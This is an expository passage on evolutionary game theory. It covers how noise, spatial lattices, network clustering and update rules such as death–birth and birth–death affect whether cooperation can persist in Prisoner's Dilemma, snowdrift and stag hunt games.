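This condition is very hard to meet. With single births, v₂ is 1, so the reversal cannot happen. Wang and colleagues simulated populations whose members produce litters of random size, including one with M = 100 and v₂ = 140. In the version with Poisson-distributed litter sizes, their parameters imply that each extra point of payoff makes litters about 1.3% larger and 1.3% less frequent, while total births rise by less than 0.1%. Defectors therefore gain very little in average births and take on much more risk. The effect is still tiny at the simulations' weak selection (s = 0.001). From an even split, the formula gives cooperators a 50.07% chance of taking over, or 49.9% with M = 200.

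Field studies of many kinds of organism have found that offspring numbers vary much more than they would if births were single and random. But this is evidence for a large v₁, which only brings the cooperators' chance closer to the neutral value. For the reversal to occur, the part of reproduction that depends on payoffs must be extremely variable, and the required variability grows in proportion to the population. This condition is easier to meet in a small population that grows slowly, where v₂ only has to exceed the initial number of individuals.

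In other games, the noise multiplies the payoff difference in the replicator equation by 1 − v₂/M. If v₂ is greater than M, the stability of every rest point reverses, so a snowdrift game behaves like a stag hunt and vice versa.

### Noise that affects everyone at once

Unlike demographic noise, environmental noise does not average out in large populations, because a drought or a change in prices affects everyone at the same time. In Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, a single random number shifts all the payoffs in each generation, by an amount that can differ between pairs of strategies. Fitness is e^(sπ), and strategies spread by a birth–death process. For a large population under weak selection, the replicator equation becomes

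dx/dt = sx(1−x)[π_C − π_D + (1/2 − x)(σ_C − σ_D)²]

where x is the cooperators' share, π_C and π_D are average payoffs, and σ_C and σ_D are the sizes of the payoff fluctuations multiplied by √s. The population size does not appear in the equation. The new term favours whichever strategy is in the minority, provided that the noise affects the two strategies differently.

Suppose 10% of the population cooperates, and cooperators are twice as fit as defectors in good generations and half as fit in bad ones. The chance that the next parent is a cooperator is then 18.2% in a good generation and 5.3% in a bad one. If good and bad generations are equally common, the average is 11.7%, so cooperation spreads. If 90% of the population cooperates, the same fluctuations make cooperation decline.

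In the donation game, with fluctuations proportional to payoffs, cooperators and defectors can coexist in a large population, with cooperators at a share of

x = 1/2 − 1/(k²c)

if k, the relative size of the fluctuations after multiplying by √s, is greater than √(2/c). With c = 1 and k = 2, a quarter of the population cooperates, whereas the replicator equation predicts none. Cooperators can approach half the population in this way but never exceed it.

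The fluctuations have to be large. With c = 1 and s = 0.1, their standard deviation must be about 4.5 times the average payoffs. Cooperating then earns more than defecting in about 41% of generations, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only on average. With s = 1, a standard deviation of about 1.4 times the average payoffs is enough, according to the same formula.

That formula comes from a weak-selection approximation, but Wang and colleagues found that it remains useful when selection is stronger. In a coordination game with three interior rest points, increasing s left the number of rest points unchanged and moved them only a little. Their classification of two-strategy games also kept its overall form under strong selection, although the boundaries between outcomes shifted slightly.

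The choice of update rule matters more. Environmental noise has the same effect under death–birth updating and imitation in proportion to fitness, but no effect under pairwise comparison with the Fermi rule. Under the Fermi rule, a payoff advantage raises the chance of copying by as much as an equal disadvantage lowers it, so the effects of good and bad generations cancel out. The speed of environmental change also matters. If conditions change much more slowly than strategies spread, the population in a Prisoner's Dilemma with proportional noise spends most of its time near full defection or full cooperation, depending on current conditions.

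Demographic noise is negligible in this model if 1/√N is much smaller than s, which for s = 0.1 means a population much larger than 100. In smaller populations, the two kinds of noise together can make a lone cooperator more likely to take over than a lone defector, even in a donation game where demographic noise alone could not. This requires the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors to fluctuate much more against defectors than against cooperators. Fluctuations proportional to the payoffs of the donation game do not meet this condition, because the gap is the cost c against either opponent.

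## Lattices and the survival of clustered cooperators

All the models so far let any individual meet any other. The simplest way to drop that assumption is to put the players on a lattice, a regular grid with one player in each cell, where players interact with and copy only their neighbours. Copying places cooperators next to other cooperators, which can let them survive in games where the replicator equation predicts that they die out. How much this helps them depends on the game, the grid and especially the update rule.

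On a square grid, players have four neighbours if only shared sides count, or eight if diagonals count too. On a triangular grid they have six. In each round, everyone plays once with each neighbour and adds up the payoffs. Modellers usually join opposite edges of the grid so no player sits at a border.

### Payoffs at the edge of a cluster

The earliest lattice models used unconditional imitation, in which each player adopts the strategy of its highest-earning neighbour unless the player itself earned at least as much. This rule involves no chance, so one can predict what will happen to a cluster from the payoffs along its edge.

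In *Spatial Games*, Nowak (2006) studies the Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid where each player has eight neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns T from a cooperator, and the other payoffs are zero or negligibly small. A cooperator loses almost nothing by facing a defector (S = 0), so this is the mildest possible Prisoner's Dilemma.

On a long, straight edge between cooperators and defectors, each cooperator has five cooperating neighbours, two beside it and three behind, so it earns 5. Each defector on the edge has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3T.

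- If T is below 5/3, the defector's best-paid neighbour is a cooperator, so it switches. The whole edge moves forward by one row.
- If T is between 5/3 and 8/3, the defector keeps its strategy. The cooperator does too, because the cooperators in the row behind it earn 8, which is more than 3T. The edge stays where it is.
- If T is above 8/3, the cooperators on the edge switch and the cluster shrinks.

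Corners are harder to defend. The cooperator at the corner of a square block has only three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. The defector diagonally outside it has two defecting neighbours that earn 2T each, so it switches only if T is below 3/2. A block of nine cooperators therefore has four possible fates:

| T | Block of 3 × 3 cooperators among defectors |
|---|---|
| Below 3/2 | Grows into ever larger squares |
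| 3/2 to 5/3 | Grows along its sides but not at its corners |
| 5/3 to 8/3 | Stays as it is |
| Above 8/3 | Disappears in two rounds |

A lone cooperator earns nothing and disappears in one round at any T above zero, so cooperators have to start in a group.

A lone defector among cooperators earns 8T, while its neighbours earn 7, so it converts all eight. The defectors in the resulting block earn less because they have fewer cooperators to exploit. The one in the centre now earns nothing, and those at the corners earn 5T. The block can expand only if 5T exceeds 8, the payoff of a cooperator surrounded by cooperators, so T must be above 8/5. When T is between 8/5 and 5/3, both strategies can therefore spread, cooperators along straight edges and defectors at corners.

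The same comparison works for the donation game with eight neighbours. On a straight edge, a cooperator earns 5b − 8c and a defector earns 3b, so cooperators advance if b exceeds 4c. The benefit b cancels out in the replicator equation, but it matters here because the cooperator receives two more benefits than the defector does. *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (Hauert, 2002) gives the condition for cooperators to advance at corners on a grid with four neighbours. In the donation game, a corner cooperator earns 2b − 4c and a defector earns b, so b must again exceed 4c.

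### Nowak and May's simulations

Martin Nowak and Robert May published the first influential simulations of this kind in 1992. They used the payoffs above and the eight-neighbour grid, varied T between 1 and 2, and updated all players at once. Each player also played against itself, which gives every cooperator an extra point. With this extra point, both strategies spread when T is between 9/5 and 2, instead of between 8/5 and 5/3.

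The replicator equation predicts full defection for every T above 1, but Nowak and May found that cooperators and defectors could persist together indefinitely on a lattice. With T = 1.85, the share of cooperators fluctuated around 0.318 from most starting mixes.

Nowak later described simulations without self-play on a 100 × 100 grid. At T = 1.10, most players cooperated, and the defectors formed isolated lines. At T = 1.35, most players still cooperated, but the defectors formed a connected network of lines that alternated between one and three cells wide. At T = 1.65, within the range where both strategies spread, clusters of cooperators kept growing, colliding and breaking up, yet the cooperators' overall share stayed close to 30%. At T = 1.70, a few motionless clusters of cooperators survived among defectors.

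### Simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating

Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), objected that the result depended on everyone updating at once, since members of real social groups rarely all reconsider at the same moment. They repeated one of Nowak and May's runs on a 99 × 99 grid, starting with a single defector in the middle. They obtained the same intricate, symmetrical pattern of cooperators and defectors with simultaneous updating, but when players updated one at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. They reported that this happened from every starting arrangement with at least one defector.

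Payoffs along a straight edge between cooperators and defectors explain part of this. Suppose T = 1.85 and players also play themselves. An edge cooperator scores 6 and an edge defector 5.55, so the first defector to update switches to cooperation. It now sticks out from the edge, and the defectors on either side of it touch four cooperators instead of three. Those defectors score 7.4, while the highest-scoring cooperator next to the new cooperator scores 7, so the new cooperator switches back at its next update. When a whole row switches at once, no defector on a long edge gets this higher payoff. Nowak notes more generally that random updating roughens the boundary between the two strategies, and that irregular boundaries favour defectors.

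Nowak, May and Sebastian Bonhoeffer replied in 1994. They placed cells at random in two or three dimensions, made success partly a matter of chance, and let players update in continuous time. Cooperators and defectors still coexisted over a wide range of payoffs.

Both sides were right, but for different values of T. In *Robustness and fragility*, a chapter of the online textbook *Agent-Based Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2024), Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm altered Nowak and May's model in four ways, one at a time, on an 81 × 81 grid with T = 1.85.

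| Change to the model | Long-run share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| None | About 32% |
| 4% of choices are random | About 15% |
| 5% of choices are random | About 3% |
| No self-play | None, except for a few leftover clusters |
| One player updates at a time | None |
| Two defectors earn 0.1 each instead of 0 | None, except for a few leftover clusters |

The leftover clusters appear only when nearly everyone cooperates at the start, and a little randomness removes them. Such small changes matter because an edge cooperator earns only slightly more than an edge defector, 6 compared with 5.55. Without self-play, the cooperator earns 5, and if mutual defection yields 0.1, the defector earns 6.15. Either change stops the cooperators' advance.

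The textbook then made all four changes together, with 5% random choices, but lowered T to 1.3. Cooperators rose from 25% of the population to more than half in the long run. At this T, a defector beside a newly converted cooperator earns 5.6, while the best-paid cooperator next to it earns 6, so the straight edges of cooperator clusters can advance even one player at a time.

Roca and colleagues later compared the two kinds of updating across many games. Under unconditional imitation, large differences appeared mainly in snowdrift games with S below about 0.3 and T above 5/3. The game that Huberman and Glance had chosen lies on the border of this region. When players instead copied with a probability that depended on the payoff difference, the two kinds of updating gave almost identical results.

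### The snowdrift game on a lattice

Nowak and May's work suggested that spatial structure helps cooperators in general. The snowdrift game seemed an even easier case, because cooperators survive in it without any structure. In 1996, Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli studied the Hawk–Dove game, which has the same payoff ranking, with doves as the cooperators. They did find more cooperation on a lattice than in a well-mixed population.

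In 2004, Christoph Hauert and Doebeli reported the opposite. They set S = 2 − T and varied T from 1 to 2, so the mean-field prediction falls steadily from full cooperation to none. On the lattice, cooperation was slightly above that prediction when T was low and below it at medium and high T. When T was high enough, cooperators died out, although the replicator equation predicts coexistence for any T below 2.

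Hauert and Doebeli explained this by the shape of the clusters. Suppose a player has eight neighbours, m of whom cooperate. By cooperating it earns m + (8−m)S, and by defecting it earns mT. Cooperating pays more if

m < 8S/(S+T−1) = 8x*

where x* is the mean-field share of cooperators. With T = 1.6 and S = 0.4, x* is 40%, so cooperating is the better choice for a player with up to three cooperating neighbours, and defecting is better with four or more. A cooperator on the straight edge of a compact cluster has five, and one inside has eight, so both would earn more by defecting. A lone cooperator among defectors, on the other hand, earns 3.2 while its neighbours earn only 1.6 each. Cooperators therefore do well in thin lines and small groups.

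In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player earns more by defecting, whatever its neighbours do. Cooperators can survive only if they have more cooperating neighbours than nearby defectors have, as they do in a compact cluster.

Hauert's online tutorial on EvoLudo shows the difference by starting both games with a broad, straight stripe of cooperators. In both, the stripe expands at first and its edges become rough, which lets defectors in. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, small compact clusters break away and move among the defectors. In the snowdrift game, cooperators grow outwards in branches, and even single cooperators that break off can survive, while defectors invade the original stripe until only a skeleton is left.

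Roca and colleagues accepted that the clusters look different but not that this explains why the studies disagreed. The payoffs change continuously as S passes through zero and the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes the snowdrift game. Nowak and May's game lies almost exactly on this border, so it would be hard to explain why the lattice's effect should suddenly change there from helping cooperators to harming them.

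Roca and colleagues traced the disagreement to the update rule. Nowak and May, like Killingback and Doebeli, had used unconditional imitation, whereas Hauert and Doebeli had used the replicator rule, which gives the replicator equation in a large well-mixed population. Under this rule, a player picks a random neighbour and copies it, if it earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. When Roca and colleagues ran both games under both rules, the rule made more difference than the game. In the snowdrift game, the lattice raised cooperation for T up to about 1.7 under unconditional imitation, but only up to about 1.15 under the replicator rule. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators also survived only at low T under the replicator rule. The lattice cannot reduce cooperation below the mean-field prediction in that game, because the prediction is already zero.

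### Lattices, random networks and well-mixed populations

On a lattice, unlike in a well-mixed population, each player has only a few fixed partners, and those partners are often neighbours of one another. To separate the effects of these two differences, Roca and colleagues also simulated networks that link players at random but give each one as many neighbours as on the lattice.

They covered 1,681 games, with S from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2, both in steps of 0.05. For each game they ran 100 simulations of 10,000 rounds with 10,000 players, half of whom started as cooperators. Their cooperation index was the final share of cooperators, averaged over all the games of one type.

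The mean-field formulas give a baseline index of 1 for the harmony game and 0 for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The baseline is 0.5 for the stag hunt, because x* is below the starting share of one half in exactly half of those games. It is also 0.5 for the snowdrift game, because x* averages one half. The table shows how structure changed these values.

| Population and update rule | Stag hunt | Snowdrift game | Prisoner's Dilemma |
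|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Random network, replicator rule | Slightly higher | Slightly lower | Almost unchanged |
| Lattice with 6 or 8 neighbours, replicator rule | Much higher | Lower | Almost unchanged |
| Lattice with 6 or 8 neighbours, Moran rule | Somewhat higher | Little changed | Little changed |
| Lattice with 6 or 8 neighbours, unconditional imitation | Close to 1 | Higher | Higher |

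Under the Moran rule, a player keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, with probability proportional to payoff, so it sometimes copies a neighbour who did worse.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the lattice substantially raised cooperation only under unconditional imitation, and even then it did not do so in most games on the eight-neighbour grid. A straight edge of cooperators advances on this grid when 5 + 3S > 3T, or T − S < 5/3. About 22% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas in the range that Roca and colleagues studied meet this condition, compared with 94% of the stag hunts. With six neighbours, the condition is T − S < 2, which half of the Prisoner's Dilemmas and all of the stag hunts meet.

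These results contradicted Hauert's 2002 survey, which had found the benefits of spatial structure to be fairly robust, including in a small but important range of Prisoner's Dilemmas. Hauert had let a 51 × 51 grid settle for 24 generations and averaged over the next 24, so that no strategy had time to spread around the whole grid. Roca and colleagues found that grids of this size need well over 1,000 steps to settle when copying is partly random. As Hauert had acknowledged, stopping early overstates the share of a strategy that is slowly dying out. Hauert and Roca's group disagree less about the overall effect of structure. In *Spatial effects in social dilemmas* (2006), a later study of group games, Hauert concluded that structure helps in a quite limited range of Prisoner's Dilemma-type interactions and often does harm in snowdrift-type ones.

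### Why coordination games benefit most

The stag hunt is the game in which lattices helped cooperators under every imitation rule that Roca and colleagues tried at strong selection. In one example, S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, which puts x* at 65%. A well-mixed population that starts with 50% cooperators ends up all defecting, but a population with the same starting share on a grid where each individual has eight neighbours ended up all cooperating, even under the replicator rule.

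When strategies are placed at random, some cooperators happen to have six or seven cooperating neighbours and others only two or three. Those with few soon disappear, while those with many are locally above the 65% threshold, so they earn more than nearby defectors and convert them. Whether cooperation keeps spreading depends on clustering, the probability that two neighbours of the same player are also neighbours of each other. If clustering is high, a newly converted player is already next to several of the cooperators who surrounded the player it copied. It therefore starts above the threshold too, and the cluster keeps growing.

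In the snowdrift game, the same local clustering works against cooperators. Selection balances when the share of cooperators among players' neighbors is about x*. Because cooperators cluster, this local share is higher than their share of the whole population, so the overall share settles below x*. The effect is smaller than in the stag hunt because clusters break up soon after they start to form.

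Comparing networks supports this account. Clustering is zero on a square grid with four neighbours, 0.4 on a triangular grid with six, and about 0.43 on a square grid with eight. Lattices and random networks gave similar results with four neighbours but sharply different results with six or eight. Roca and colleagues also rewired 1% of a lattice's links at random, which greatly shortens the typical path between two players but leaves most of the clustering intact. The population reached almost the same final level of cooperation, but faster.

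This also resolved an older dispute. In 2001, Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod found that random networks sustained as much cooperation as lattices, and concluded that the key factor was keeping the same partners. Ifti and colleagues later concluded that clustering mattered. Cohen's group had used grids with four neighbours per site, which have no clustering for randomisation to remove, while Ifti's group had used grids with eight.

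High clustering isn't always enough for cooperation to spread. Roca and colleagues describe highly clustered networks made of fully connected groups with only a few links between them. Cooperation develops there much as it does on a square grid with no clustering. The triangles of mutual neighbours also have to overlap across the whole network, as they do on a clustered lattice.

The starting share of cooperators still matters under the replicator rule, since it determines how many players are locally above the threshold. It hardly matters under unconditional imitation, because a single 2 × 3 block of cooperators can be enough to take over an eight-neighbour grid. If a randomly chosen third of 10,000 players cooperate, the grid is likely to start with about 27 such blocks.

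The effect of structure largely disappears when players work out their own best choice instead of imitating neighbours. Roca and colleagues found that, under this best-response rule, cooperation was close to the mean-field prediction on nearly all the networks they tested. In the snowdrift game, the share of cooperators changed in steps, as expected if each player compares a whole number of cooperating neighbours with 8x*. The exception was the stag hunt on lattices, where structure helped cooperators if their initial share was below one half and hurt them equally if it was above.

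### Extinction thresholds and selection intensity

On a lattice, a small rise in T can eliminate cooperators or sharply reduce their number. Under unconditional imitation, the change is abrupt because payoffs are sums over a few neighbours. As T passes 5/3, every long, straight edge of cooperators stops advancing. Nowak lists only 11 values of T between 1 and 2 at which the behaviour of the eight-neighbour grid can change, and raising T between these values has no effect.

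If copying is partly random, cooperators decline to zero steeply but without a jump. Close to the threshold, they survive in small clusters whose size varies by chance. A cluster that grows often splits in two, and one that shrinks is likely to vanish. Cooperation lasts only as long as clusters split at least as often as they vanish. The same kind of transition occurs in directed percolation, a model of anything that spreads between neighbours and can die out, such as an infection. In two dimensions, the share of cooperators near the threshold is roughly proportional to the distance between T and the threshold, raised to the power 0.58. Halving that distance removes about a third of the remaining cooperators, and the decline is steepest just before they disappear.

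Most of these results assume strong selection. Roca and colleagues varied the intensity of selection, β, using the Fermi rule on the eight-neighbour lattice. At β = 10, the results were similar to those under the replicator rule. As β fell to 1 and then 0.1, the outcomes approached those of a well-mixed population. The lattice raised cooperation in the stag hunt and lowered it in the snowdrift game under strong selection, but under weak selection it raised or lowered cooperation in both games, depending on the payoffs.

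When β is small, copying still makes neighbours alike, but a cluster of cooperators usually breaks up before its higher payoffs can make it grow.

Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, compare weak and stronger selection on a 100 × 100 grid with S = 0 and T = 1.7. At each step a random player dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty cell, with fitness e^(βπ). Under weak selection (β = 0.01), the pattern resembled pure drift, and one strategy soon took over. Under stronger selection (β = 0.1), cooperators and defectors formed a lasting, constantly changing mixture. Theorists can calculate the exact probability that a strategy takes over in the limit of weak selection, but they still rely mostly on simulation to study lasting mixtures under stronger selection.

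## Regular networks under weak selection

When selection is weak, strategies spread through a network almost as they would by chance, with a small correction for payoffs that theorists can calculate. The results are simplest on regular networks, where every individual has the same number of neighbours, k, called the degree. A ring has k = 2, and the lattices above have k = 4, 6 or 8. In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) found that, under one way of updating strategies, selection favours cooperation in the donation game if b/c is greater than k. The rule fails completely under another way of updating that looks almost the same.

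### Deriving the rule

The rule applies to death–birth updating, in which each step has two parts:

1. A randomly chosen individual dies, whatever its payoff.
2. Its neighbours compete to fill the empty place with their offspring, and each wins with a probability proportional to its fitness.

When the model is interpreted as learning, a random individual gives up its strategy and copies a neighbour's, and neighbours with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied. Everyone plays the donation game with all k neighbours and adds up the payoffs, so cooperating reduces an individual's total payoff by kc.

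The replicator equation has only one variable, the cooperators' share x. Ohtsuki and colleagues added a second with pair approximation, which tracks pairs of neighbours but ignores larger patterns. As before, p is the chance that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates, and q is the chance that a defector's neighbour does.

On a network, p and q settle long before x has changed much. Every birth and death rearranges the neighbours, whatever the payoffs, but in a very large network x changes only through payoff differences, which are tiny under weak selection. To find where p and q settle, we can therefore ignore payoffs and count the links between cooperators. When a cooperator's offspring replaces a defector, it has its parent as a neighbour and, on average, (k−1)q other cooperators, so the network gains 1 + (k−1)q links of this kind. When a defector's offspring replaces a cooperator, the network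 loses (k−1)p of them. Without selection, these two events are equally common, so the number of links stops changing when

(k−1)(p − q) = 1

In addition, every link between a cooperator and a defector has one end at each, so x(1−p) must equal (1−x)q. Together, the two conditions give

p = x(k−2)/(k−1) + 1/(k−1) and q = x(k−2)/(k−1)

Suppose each individual has four neighbours (k = 4) and 10% of the population cooperates. Then 40% of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, but only 6.7% of a defector's do. Even when cooperators are extremely rare, about a third of their neighbours cooperate, because offspring settle next to their parents.

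Now suppose that a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty place. The individual that died had either helped both of them or neither, so any difference in the help they received comes from their other k−1 neighbours. The cooperator has received b(k−1)p on average and paid ck, while the defector has received b(k−1)q. As Ohtsuki and colleagues point out, the cooperator is therefore ahead by b(k−1)(p−q) − ck, which is simply b − ck. Payoffs matter only if the empty place has neighbours of both types. Averaging over how often that happens gives the slow equation for x, with time in rounds of N deaths:

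dx/dt = w × (k−2)/(k−1) × x(1−x)(b − ck)

The benefit b cancelled out in the well-mixed donation game, but it matters on a regular network because the competing cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. That extra neighbour adds b to the cooperator's payoff, while helping all k neighbours subtracts ck. If b/c is greater than k, cooperators spread from any starting share.

Wang and colleagues' review of spatial reciprocity lists three assumptions behind pair approximation: the population is infinite, everyone has the same number of neighbours, and the network has no triangles, meaning that no two neighbours of the same individual are neighbours of each other. A fourth assumption is weak selection. The equation also gives no prediction for a ring, where k = 2, because its right-hand side is then zero. An exact calculation is possible on a ring because the descendants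 of one cooperator always form a single unbroken block, and the critical ratio is again k.

In a large finite population, the same condition, b/c > k, determines whether a lone cooperator's chance of taking over exceeds the neutral value of 1/N. Ohtsuki and colleagues tested this with a million simulated invasions per setting, on rings, lattices and random networks of 100 or 500 individuals. Cooperators exceeded the neutral chance only when b/c was above k, and they sometimes needed a higher ratio, especially in the smaller populations.

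### The exact threshold in a finite network

Taylor, Day and Wild (2007), in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*, derived the correction for a population of N, on networks that look the same from every position. Chen (2013), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, then proved it for every connected regular network. Under weak selection, a lone cooperator in a random position takes over with probability

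ρ ≈ 1/N + (w/2N)[b(N−2k) − ck(N−2)]

If N is greater than 2k, selection therefore favours cooperation when

b/c > (N−2)/(N/k − 2)

| Neighbours (k) | Critical ratio, N = 100 | Critical ratio, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4.26 | 4.02 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 10.2 |
| 25 | 49 | 26.3 |
| 40 | 196 | 43.4 |
| 50 | None | 55.4 |

Passing the threshold only slightly changes the probability that cooperation takes over. With N = 100, k = 4, c = 1 and w = 0.001, a lone cooperator takes over 1.034% of the time if b is 5 and 0.988% if b is 4, compared with 1% under neutral drift.

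The threshold disappears once k reaches N/2. In effect, the competing cooperator's lead in cooperating neighbours is (N−2k)/(N−2) instead of 1. Offspring settle near their parents, which gives cooperators more cooperating neighbours, but no cooperator is its own neighbour, which gives them fewer. In a large, sparse network, the first effect is much stronger and the lead is close to 1. At k = N/2 the two effects cancel, so both competitors receive equal help and no benefit is large enough to outweigh the cost. If all individuals are neighbours, the lead is −1, as in a well-mixed population.

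Chen's threshold is the same for any number of randomly placed cooperators, if we compare their fixation probability with the neutral probability for that number. Particular arrangements can raise or lower the critical ratio. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) showed that placing a second cooperator next to the first can lower the critical ratio. On some small networks, a lone cooperator has no finite critical ratio, but a well-placed group does. On large networks the arrangement hardly matters, because the critical ratio approaches k for every arrangement.

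The exact formula for the donation game's threshold contains N and k but no measure of clustering, so triangles in the network don't affect the threshold, although pair approximation assumes that there are none. Clustering did matter in the simulations by Roca and colleagues, where it largely determined how much a lattice helped stag hunters under strong selection. It can also matter under weak selection. Wang and colleagues note that the exact threshold depends on clustering in the public goods game, in which a whole group shares what its members contribute, and pair approximation misses this.

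### Competition between neighbours

Birth–death updating reverses the order of events. An individual is chosen from the whole population to reproduce, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. In a well-mixed population, this is almost equivalent to death–birth updating, but on a regular network it never favours cooperation, however large b is.

Pair approximation gives the same p and q as before, so cooperators are just as clustered, but under birth–death updating a cooperator competes directly with neighbouring defectors. Cooperators' share of the network grows when a cooperator replaces a neighbouring defector and shrinks when the defector replaces it. The cooperator still has, on average, one more cooperator among its other k−1 neighbours than the defector has among its own. But the defector also receives b from the cooperator. Both therefore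 receive the same amount of help, and the cooperator's payoff is lower by its full cost, ck.

The usual explanation is that under birth–death updating, cooperators help the neighbours who compete with them for places. Under death–birth updating, rivals are two steps apart, on either side of an empty place, so a cooperator mostly helps individuals who are not its rivals. *Games on graphs* (Allen and Nowak, 2014) made this precise for networks that look the same from every position. Selection favours cooperation under birth–death updating if a typical cooperator earns more than its neighbours do on average, and under death–birth updating if it earns more than its neighbours' neighbours do on average.

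However, they argue that the usual explanation "appears incomplete". When individuals play the game with one set of neighbours and compete for places with another, cooperators no longer help their rivals, yet birth–death updating still never favours them. Allen and Nowak give a more direct reason. Two random steps from a cooperator can lead back to that cooperator, so the individual reached is more likely to be a cooperator than an immediate neighbour is. A cooperator's neighbours therefore receive more help than the cooperator does.

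In a finite population on a regular network, a cooperator's disadvantage under birth–death updating is proportional to c(N−1) + b, as it is in a well-mixed population. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (2019) extends this result to a wider class of networks, on which structure does not affect whether weak selection favours a strategy under birth–death updating.

Two other rules are better suited to modelling learning than reproduction. Under imitation updating, a random individual either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to fitness. Under pairwise comparison, a random individual compares itself with one random neighbour, as in the Fermi rule.

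| Update rule | Where payoffs count | Critical b/c, large network | Critical b/c, N = 100 and k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death–birth | Among the neighbours of an empty place | k | 4.26 |
| Imitation | Among a learner and its neighbours | k + 2 | 6.56 |
| Birth–death | Across the whole population, to choose a parent | None | None |
| Pairwise comparison | Between a learner and one neighbour | None | None |

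Imitation updating works like death–birth updating, except that the learner also competes with its neighbors and may keep its own strategy. A defector at the edge of a cluster of cooperators earns more than a cooperator there, so it is less likely to switch. Ohtsuki and colleagues point out that imitation amounts to giving each individual a link to itself. If we count both ends of that link, everyone has k + 2 connections, and the death–birth rule holds with k + 2 in place of k.

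Whether cooperators can benefit depends less on the order of birth and death than on the step at which payoffs count. They can benefit when the first individual is chosen at random and fitness then decides among its neighbours. In the two processes above, fitness affects reproduction. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* also considers versions in which it affects survival. If a random individual reproduces and its neighbours with the lowest fitness are the most likely to die and make room, the condition for cooperation is the same as under death–birth updating. If low fitness makes an individual more likely to die, and a random neighbour then fills the place, cooperation never has the advantage.

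Real populations do not strictly follow either order. In *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013) argue that the success of cooperation should not depend on an assumption modellers make for convenience, and propose a process that mixes the two. If a fraction s of the steps follow the death–birth rule and the rest follow the birth–death rule, adding the two pair-approximation equations gives a critical ratio of k/s. With four neighbours and an even mixture, b/c must be above 8. Cooperation is therefore possible with only some death–birth steps, but the required b/c rises in inverse proportion to s.

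Cooperation also depends on overlap between the neighbours an individual plays with and those it competes with. Under death–birth updating, suppose that each individual plays with g others and competes for places in a network of degree h, and that l neighbours belong to both sets. On large symmetric networks, Allen and Nowak's condition then becomes b/c > gh/l. If each set has four members, the critical ratio is 4 when the sets are identical and 8 when they share only two members. If they share none, cooperators cannot gain, because their help never reaches the neighbours who are likely to have the same strategy. Mutation also hinders cooperation by putting defectors inside clusters of cooperators. The critical ratio rose with the mutation rate on every family of networks that Allen and his collaborators examined.

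### The replicator equation on graphs

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, extended pair approximation to games with any payoffs and any number of strategies. On a very large regular network with k of at least 3, weak selection gives

dx_i/dt = x_i [Σ_j (a_ij + m_ij) x_j − f̄]

This is the ordinary replicator equation, except that structure adds a correction m_ij to each payoff a_ij. Under death–birth updating, the correction is

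m_ij = [(k+1)a_ii + a_ij − a_ji − (k+1)a_jj] / [(k+1)(k−2)]

Strategy i gains most from a high payoff against its own kind, a_ii, because clusters bring like together. It also gains from earning much from strategy j while giving it little. Whatever i gains in this way, j loses, so the average payoff f̄ is unchanged, and the correction shrinks to zero as k grows. Under birth–death updating and pairwise comparison, all four payoffs count equally:

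m_ij = (a_ii + a_ij − a_ji − a_jj) / (k−2)

Imitation lies in between, with weights of k+3 on payoffs within a strategy and 3 on payoffs between strategies, divided by (k+3)(k−2).

Take the donation game with b = 5, c = 1 and k = 4. Under death–birth updating, a cooperator's correction against a defector is 1.4, and the game becomes:

| Payoff to the row player | Other cooperates | Other defects |
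|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | −1 + 1.4 = 0.4 |
| Defect | 5 − 1.4 = 3.6 | 0 |

Cooperators now do better than defectors against either opponent. If b is 3, the correction is only 0.6 and defectors still do better. In general, a cooperator's advantage is k(b − ck)/[(k+1)(k−2)], which is positive when b/c exceeds k.

In other Prisoner's Dilemmas, the correction can produce outcomes that are impossible in a well-mixed population. Ohtsuki and Nowak give two examples with k = 3 and death–birth updating. In the first, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 8 and a lone cooperator gets 0. On the network, this game behaves like a snowdrift game, and half the population cooperates. In the second, the payoffs are 15, 8, 16 and 0, in the same order. This game behaves like a stag hunt, and cooperators take over if they start above 5/7 of the population.

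The choice of update rule matters most visibly in the snowdrift game. In the earlier example with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, the correction changes the cooperators' share from one third to (1 + m)/3, where m is the correction to a cooperator's payoff against a defector.

| Neighbours (k) | Death–birth | Imitation | Birth–death or pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| 4 | 70% | 55% | 17% |
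| 8 | 48% | 44% | 28% |
| Very many | 33% | 33% | 33% |

With three neighbours, the same payoffs lead to full cooperation under one update rule and full defection under another. This difference is relevant to the disagreement over lattices. Hauert and Doebeli found less cooperation on a lattice with one of their update rules, and Ohtsuki and Nowak note that this rule corresponds to pairwise comparison. The results can only be compared qualitatively, because Hauert and Doebeli did not study weak selection.

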